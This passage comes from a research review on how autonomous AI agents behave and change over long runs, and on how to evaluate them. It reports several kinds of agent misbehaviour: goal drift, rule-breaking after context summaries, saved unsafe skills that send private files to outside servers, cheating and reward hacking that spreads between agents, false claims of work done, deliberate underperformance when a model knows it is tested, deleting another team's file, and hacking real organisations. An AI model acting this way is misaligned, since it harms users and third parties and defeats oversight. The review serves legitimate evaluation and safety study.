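In another, less ambiguous version of the test, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the next ten quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, though in the hardest conditions it kept a little of what it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters.

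A long history alone doesn't seem to cause drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, drift was usually much lower. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

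### Inheriting another model's drift

Newer models resist the original pressure well. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gave the profit goal to GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted over 30 quarters.

The researchers then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from its assigned goal, along with the full record of what it had done. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal within ten quarters. Qwen, and Gemini without extended reasoning, generally drifted further. With extended reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to follow it. Upgrading an agent in the middle of a job carries the same risk, because the new model also gets the old model's record.

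The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents' assigned goal was to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, every model except Qwen largely recovered after taking over under pressure. Low drift was undesirable here because it meant putting insured patients first while sicker patients were dying.

Coding agents have a similar problem. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule and then 12 programming requests in random order, and ran each condition ten times. Under one rule, the agent had to skip a repeated security check to save time, but the code contained comments in favour of keeping the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it every time by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

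GPT-5 mini's violations made the code safer, so the person who wrote the rule might not have minded. But anyone who can add comments to the code could use the same weakness to do harm. When the rule was to anonymise personal data, comments about the value of complete records led Grok to export the data without anonymising it.

The comments built up as the run went on, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repeated arguments from the effect of a longer history. GPT-5 mini and Grok also increasingly broke one rule when no comments opposed it. An AI judge found no sign that they had planned to break it, so they may have failed to keep applying it.

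### Rules that disappear from a summary

Scaffolds shorten long histories by summarising them, and a summary can leave out a rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of routine work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After the scaffold had summarised the history, the models broke it in 30% of attempts. Models that never saw the rule did the forbidden thing in 47% of attempts, so summarising undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

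Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of attempts when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary and in 53% when DeepSeek-V4 wrote it. Testing only the agent's model would therefore miss much of the risk.

Chen made the summaries very short, and longer ones kept more of the rules. Violations fell to zero when the scaffold restored the rule after each summary, which took only about 47 tokens. Placing the rule in the system prompt, which scaffolds normally preserve, also kept it from being lost.

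Kirgis and colleagues report that the research agents in the CRUX #2 experiment acknowledged the limits on exploration time early in the run and later ignored them. This could be partly because they had lost the rules. Putting the rules back at intervals, as Chen did, would show whether the agents had lost them or were disregarding them.

### Whether self-improvement lasts

Some agents revise their own instructions, notes or software after each batch of tasks. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of doing this, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent went through 80 practice tasks five times. The researchers froze copies during practice and tested the best one on 55 new tasks of the same kinds and 80 from other subjects.

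| Method | What the agent changes | Success on similar new tasks | Success in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | Its whole scaffold | 40.0% to 49.1% | 22.5% to 28.8% |
| ACE | A collection of strategies | 30.9% to 34.5% | 22.5% to 25.0% |
| TF-GRPO | Lessons from groups of attempts | 30.9% to 34.5% | 26.3% to 23.8% |

These differences are small. AHE's gain on similar tasks is five extra tasks out of 55, and the other methods each gained two.

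Progress was also uneven. The AHE agent could solve 34 of the 80 practice tasks at the start, six after the fourth round and 43 at the end. A bad edit had broken how its scaffold put messages together, and the last round repaired it. Testing only at the beginning and end would have missed the drop. Another AHE agent, which practised only on exam questions, improved for a while but could solve none of the test tasks by the end.

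Gains on practice tasks often carry over only partly to new tasks. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, studied skills, which are saved procedures that an agent loads before starting work. Of 21 skills that improved results on practice tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same type, 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

One agent's skill included an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one. The agent rewrote the instruction so that it applied to every task, which raised its practice score by five points and lowered its score on new tasks by five. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports the same problem with lessons that agents write for themselves. Broadly worded lessons did more damage than specific ones because agents applied them to tasks that only looked similar.

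Testing each revision before keeping it may help. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes agents that kept a change to their written instructions only after comparing it with the previous version. In three runs, they succeeded in 11 to 15 more episodes out of 54 on tasks they had never practised. A simpler method without this test lost its gain, but it also lacked memory and other features, so the test may not explain the whole difference. SkillOpt, one of the methods Piao and colleagues examined, also tests its edits, but its gains on new spreadsheet tasks were still far smaller than its gains during practice.

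The evidence that improvements carry over to a very different field is weaker. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents that had learned to improve themselves at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then moved on to grading olympiad mathematics. They did slightly better than agents starting from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. Learning new tasks can also make an agent worse at earlier ones. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) reports that some methods helped agents remember earlier tasks but made them worse at using new tools and skills, so the two abilities need to be tested separately.

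### Bad habits that agents save

An agent can also save a harmful procedure and reuse it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to a team server, and to save this as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone in a new session asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent writes a script that sends the files to an outside server.

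Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and self-improvement methods, and cleared everything except the saved skills between tasks. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, and in 15 they later caused harm during innocent tasks in a new session. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were deliberately malicious, so ordinary users would presumably see these failures less often. Checking skills both when an agent saved them and when it reused them cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

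Harmless requests can have a similar effect. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) had personal assistants update themselves in response to ordinary feedback, such as pressure to be more thorough. The researchers then switched off updating and compared each assistant with a copy that had never updated. The updated assistants completed more tasks in all but one comparison, but also did things like disclosing access details that a request didn't call for. Because the researchers revised the tests to look for cases where only the updated assistant failed, the results show that self-modification can cause such failures, but not how often it does.

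An agent's behaviour may become unsafe suddenly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent in a service job whose behaviour stayed safe as its memory grew, then became much less safe at round 60. A safety test after 50 rounds would have found nothing wrong. Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE*, note that a record of an agent's starting prompt doesn't capture what it has since learned. They propose saving the agent's whole state at intervals, which would also let its owner restore a version from before its behaviour got worse.

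### Comparing this year's model with last year's

When a new model is given an old test, its results may be hard to compare with an earlier model's because the conditions may have changed. If the test uses the live web, sites may have new layouts or stricter bot checks, and people may respond differently, as they did to the AI Village's second fundraiser. Running both models in the same week avoids this problem, if the old model is still available.

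The scaffold is a harder problem, because the best one for an old model may be a poor one for its successor. When Zheng and colleagues moved self-improved scaffolds between models, the one developed with GPT-5.4 raised that model's success rate by 5.5 points and lowered GLM's by 7.3. Keeping the old scaffold could make a new model look worse than it is, while changing it mixes the scaffold's effect with the model's, as in Project Vend.

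A published test may also end up in a new model's training data. The usual risk is a higher score, since the model may have seen the answers. But the score can also fall, as may have happened when Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench. New private tasks would prevent this, but researchers would then need to run the old models on them too.

Even an experiment that closely follows an earlier one can differ in ways that affect the result. Menon and colleagues wrote more explicit instructions than Arike and colleagues had used, and they changed the drift score so that an agent could recover. For example, an agent might get the same sum to invest every quarter, put it all into the wrong stocks for 15 quarters, then sell them and invest correctly for another 15. If prices stay constant and the agent makes no mistakes without pressure, its final drift score is 0.33 under the original 2025 formula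 and zero under the revised 2026 one.

Menon and colleagues also ran GPT-4o mini under the new conditions and it still drifted, which supports their claim that the newer models resisted pressure better. But their test can't show how much better, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it that Arike and colleagues had advised against using it to compare future models. The newer models might behave quite differently in a longer or more complicated job. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* also cites research in which many leading models broke rules or deceived people under pressure, and newer generations were not reliably safer.

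### What changed in the earlier experiments

Most of the long experiments recorded real changes but were not designed to separate the causes.

| Experiment | What changed | What the researchers could not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | The shop lost money less often in its second phase | The new models from the new tools, procedures and staff |
| AI Village | Newer models did more work but raised less money | The models from their audience, and each model from its accumulated memories |
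| Island study | Identical agents developed different habits | Chance from the effect of the agents' notes, in most cases |
| 936 research agents | Agents corrected their own work and cited negative results | Habits spreading between agents from the effect of incentives |
| OpenLife | Agents posted more without a prompt from anyone | The agents' own development from their new instructions |
| Emergence World | Gemini's agents committed crimes more often over time | Drift in each agent from the influence of its neighbours |

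The island study came closest to isolating a cause, because the researchers tested the effect of individual notes. The AI Village's organisers could run a similar test by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes to a different model. If that model also began to blame its mistakes on a hostile environment, the notes would be the more likely cause.

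## What these methods can and cannot establish

Researchers use six main methods to study agents that work with little supervision. Each method answers some questions better than others and has its own main source of error.

| Method | Example | What agents can do | How they behave | How they change | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks | METR's time horizons | Yes, on average | Partly, if someone reads the logs | Yes, from model to model | The tasks are tidier than real jobs |
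| Open-world tests | The iPhone app | Yes, at their best | Yes | Only within the run | One or two runs, with some human help |
| Field observation | The AI Village, the office shop | Partly | Yes | Yes, but rarely why | Many things change at once |
| Task-free runs | The virtual island | Very little | Yes, when they can choose | Yes, within the run | The wording of the prompts |
| Simulations | Vending-Bench, Emergence World | Partly | Yes | Yes, if researchers repeat the runs | Agents may treat the setting as a game |
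| Usage records | Claude Code sessions | Partly | Partly | Yes, over months | Users and their tasks change, and the outcome is usually unknown |

A finding is more convincing when methods with different weaknesses produce it. For example, the agent managing a San Francisco shop lost track of its own attendance policy, and models in controlled tests broke rules after a summary left them out. The shop was a single case and the tests used unusually short summaries, but neither weakness affects the other result.

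### What a few runs can show

Many of the best-known results come from one run, which reveals very little about how often an agent would succeed. A 95% lower bound shows how little. It is the lowest success rate at which a result this good would still occur one time in 20. If an agent's true success rate is p, its chance of succeeding in all of n runs is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

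If an agent succeeds in its only run, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is only 5%, so the agent that published the iPhone app might fail 19 times out of 20 if the researchers repeated the experiment. Ten successes in ten runs raise the bound to about 74%.

A clean safety record only puts an upper bound on how often a bad event, such as deleting someone's files, happens. If the event happens in a share q of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on q of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

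| Number of runs | Lower bound on the success rate if every run succeeds | Upper bound on the rate of a bad event if no run has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

To show that an agent does something harmful in fewer than one job in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 runs without an incident. If each run cost $20,000, as the C compiler run did, the test would cost $60 million.

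Small samples can still reveal large differences. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test. If the tests were comparable attempts, the lower bounds on the two Astra models' success rates are 78% and 76%, so the results don't show which is better. But if GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its success rate is probably no higher than 22%, well below both of those bounds.

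These bounds assume that the runs are independent and that researchers count every attempt. Suppose 20 teams each run an agent once on a task it completes 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds, and successful teams are the most likely to publish. A success would still show that the agent can do the task, which may be all an app store preparing for spam needs to know.

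### Why reliability is separate from accuracy

An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed across tasks. Two agents might each succeed in 60% of their runs on ten tasks. The first passes six tasks every time and always fails the remaining four, while the second passes each task three times out of five. The first agent is much more useful, because its owner can learn which jobs to give it.

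Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They use twelve metrics across four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | How they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Run each task five times and compare the results, actions and costs |
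| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reword the instructions, change data formats and make tools fail |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | Ask how confident it is and compare the answer with the result |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm results? | Have an AI judge look for violations and rate their severity |

One measure of consistency is the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent passes a task. With five runs per task, an agent scores 1 on a task it always passes or always fails, 0.36 on a task it passes four times, and 0.04 on a task it passes three times. In the example above, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.04, although both have an accuracy of 60%. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

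Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks such as web research, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles simulated airline customers. The newer models were substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

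Progress was uneven. Most agents recovered well when a tool failed, but some did worse when researchers merely reworded the instructions. Agents tended to take the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. On the GAIA benchmark, however, they did not get noticeably better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some of the latest models got worse. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its owner still can't tell which results to check.

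Newer models also broke fewer rules. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that makes a trivial mistake in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because good results on other measures could hide a rare disaster.

The study's method of calculating the overall score may partly explain the slow improvement. Most models already scored near the maximum for handling failed tools and changed formats, so those measures had little room to rise. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and the newest models it tested predate GPT-6. It is still good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't automatically make an agent consistent.

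Consistency matters most when nobody reviews an agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be useful to someone who checks its output, but may be unacceptable if that output takes effect immediately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two further dimensions for agents that act on the outside world or keep memories. One of them, recoverability, would cover cases like the agent that lost its login details and found another way in.

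### Finding faulty tests in the logs

A low score can also come from a faulty test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues independently found many of the same errors (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, 2026).

Researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that better models failed more often than weaker ones. They gave AI judges the agent's log and the official answer, but not the grade, and asked whether the agent should have passed. They then checked each task by hand and found that 25 of the 50 were faulty. Nine had official answers that broke the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

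On average, 13 models passed 20.8% of the original tasks on all five attempts. With the faulty tasks removed, the average was 40.0%. These averages imply that the models consistently passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so half of the benchmark contributed almost nothing to their scores.

The logs also showed differences that the scores did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores overall, but in the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the rules, the customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. Both models are old, but an airline choosing between them on scores alone would have missed this difference.

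An agent's own report can't replace its log as evidence of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything, so more than half of all the reports were misleading. In the runs with misleading reports, agents also missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they covered every file.

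Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis should be a standard part of testing. They say it would still be needed with better benchmarks, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also argue that a test exists to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut that works in one test may not work anywhere else. This is their reply to the objection that only results matter in the real world.

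The third objection, which is harder to answer, is that people can't read millions of words of logs, so they use AI judges, which may make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents. Somebody then has to evaluate the judges, perhaps with more AI. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. They advise researchers to compare the judge's labels with people's labels on logs not used to adjust the judge. They also think reading a few logs closely is usually worth more than paying for extra runs.

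This reply is convincing for narrow questions. A judge can find out whether an agent opened a file by looking for the command in the log. Judging whether a research idea was worth pursuing is much harder, and AI judges that read only the text of papers were unreliable in the project with 936 research agents.

Even for narrow questions, human checks often catch false alarms but not missed cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used AI to help search old logs for cheating. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but the agency warns that the search may have missed others. People could estimate how many by reading a random sample of the logs in which the search found nothing. If they read 300 and found no cheating, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1% on the share of such logs that contain cheating, so a collection of 10,000 could still include about 100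 missed cases.

### How to make open-world tests more useful

Logs are especially important in open-world tests, where there may be only one run to study. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge seven limits of these tests:

1. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and two teams may run similar tests whose results they can't compare.
2. The tests can't rank models, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ.
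3. A success under favourable conditions doesn't show what usually happens.
4. Judging the work takes experts a lot of time.
5. The logs can be so long that even automated readers miss important behaviour.
6. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved.
7. The web changes, so comparisons across years are unsafe. An agent may even find a published account of the task it has been given.

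They also make six recommendations.

| Recommendation | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| State which ability the test measures and what a success would show | Enthusiasts and critics judged the C compiler by different standards |
| Record when, why and how people intervened | Readers can decide how much the agent did alone |
| Study the logs and publish them | Outsiders can check the findings and look for anything the team missed |
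| Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent | Reading the logs afterwards is too late to stop an unwanted email |
| Do dry runs | A fault in the set-up could spoil the only full run |
| Report the cost | Readers can judge whether a bigger budget would have achieved more |

Almost every published open-world test that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed lacked something basic: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs or a proper account of costs. Without a record of interventions, readers cannot tell whether a person secretly helped the agent, a problem that also makes posts on Moltbook hard to interpret.

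The recommendations do little about the first two limits. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because standard conditions are part of what makes benchmarks unlike real work. They don't discuss how monitoring can affect the results. If a second agent's alarm leads someone to stop or correct the agent being tested, the run no longer shows what that agent would have done unsupervised, so researchers should record each alarm as an intervention.

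### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
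|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four models with freely available weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between either of them and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

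The rates also depend on the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are level in Gray Swan's test, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another test in which Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). When questioned afterwards, models often did not admit it. CyberScoop reports that the more capable models in those tests were not more likely to cheat, and that the researchers think training methods explain the differences.

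AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a cheating model can appear to have an ability it lacks. This distorts results most on hard tasks, which researchers use to find out what the newest models can do. Suppose an agent gets away with cheating in five runs out of 100. About 6% of its passes are false on an easy task that it passes honestly 80 times, but half of its passes are false on a hard task that it passes honestly only five times.

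Cheating rates measured on agents working alone may not apply to groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents and six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

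The cheating also carried over to a different problem with no record of teammates' attempts. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Removing dishonest runs from the results is therefore not enough when agents share their work, because one agent's cheating may already have changed what the others did.

### When agents recognise a test

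A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the agent detected the test. Kapoor and colleagues note that leading models increasingly recognise tests and may change their behaviour in response, a pattern researchers call evaluation awareness.

As with the iPhone app, completing a task proves that the agent can do it, even if the agent knew it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have held back. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because a high score would count against it. In a test of conduct, good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because the agent may be behaving well only because it knows it is being tested.

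If GPT-6.2 Astra recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, the 0.8% cheating rate measured in them could be lower than its rate in real work. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, which stops models from learning them in training, but a model could still notice that a situation looks staged.

Researchers can test for such an effect by changing only what the agent is told. In a scenario designed to tempt agents to cheat, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that some models now behave much better when told they are being tested.

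Counting how often a model recognises a test is less informative than measuring how this changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness seemed to shape a choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Suppose an audit of 100 transcripts finds two harmful actions, both among the 57 that awareness didn't affect. If the model would have behaved similarly in the other 43 without that awareness, the true rate is about 3.5% instead of 2%. It could be much higher if the model recognises a test most easily in the scenarios where it would be most likely to misbehave.

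An agent that mistakes a real system for part of a test can do direct harm. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said their models had hacked into real organisations during safety testing, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). After an incident in its own tests, AISI could not yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real.
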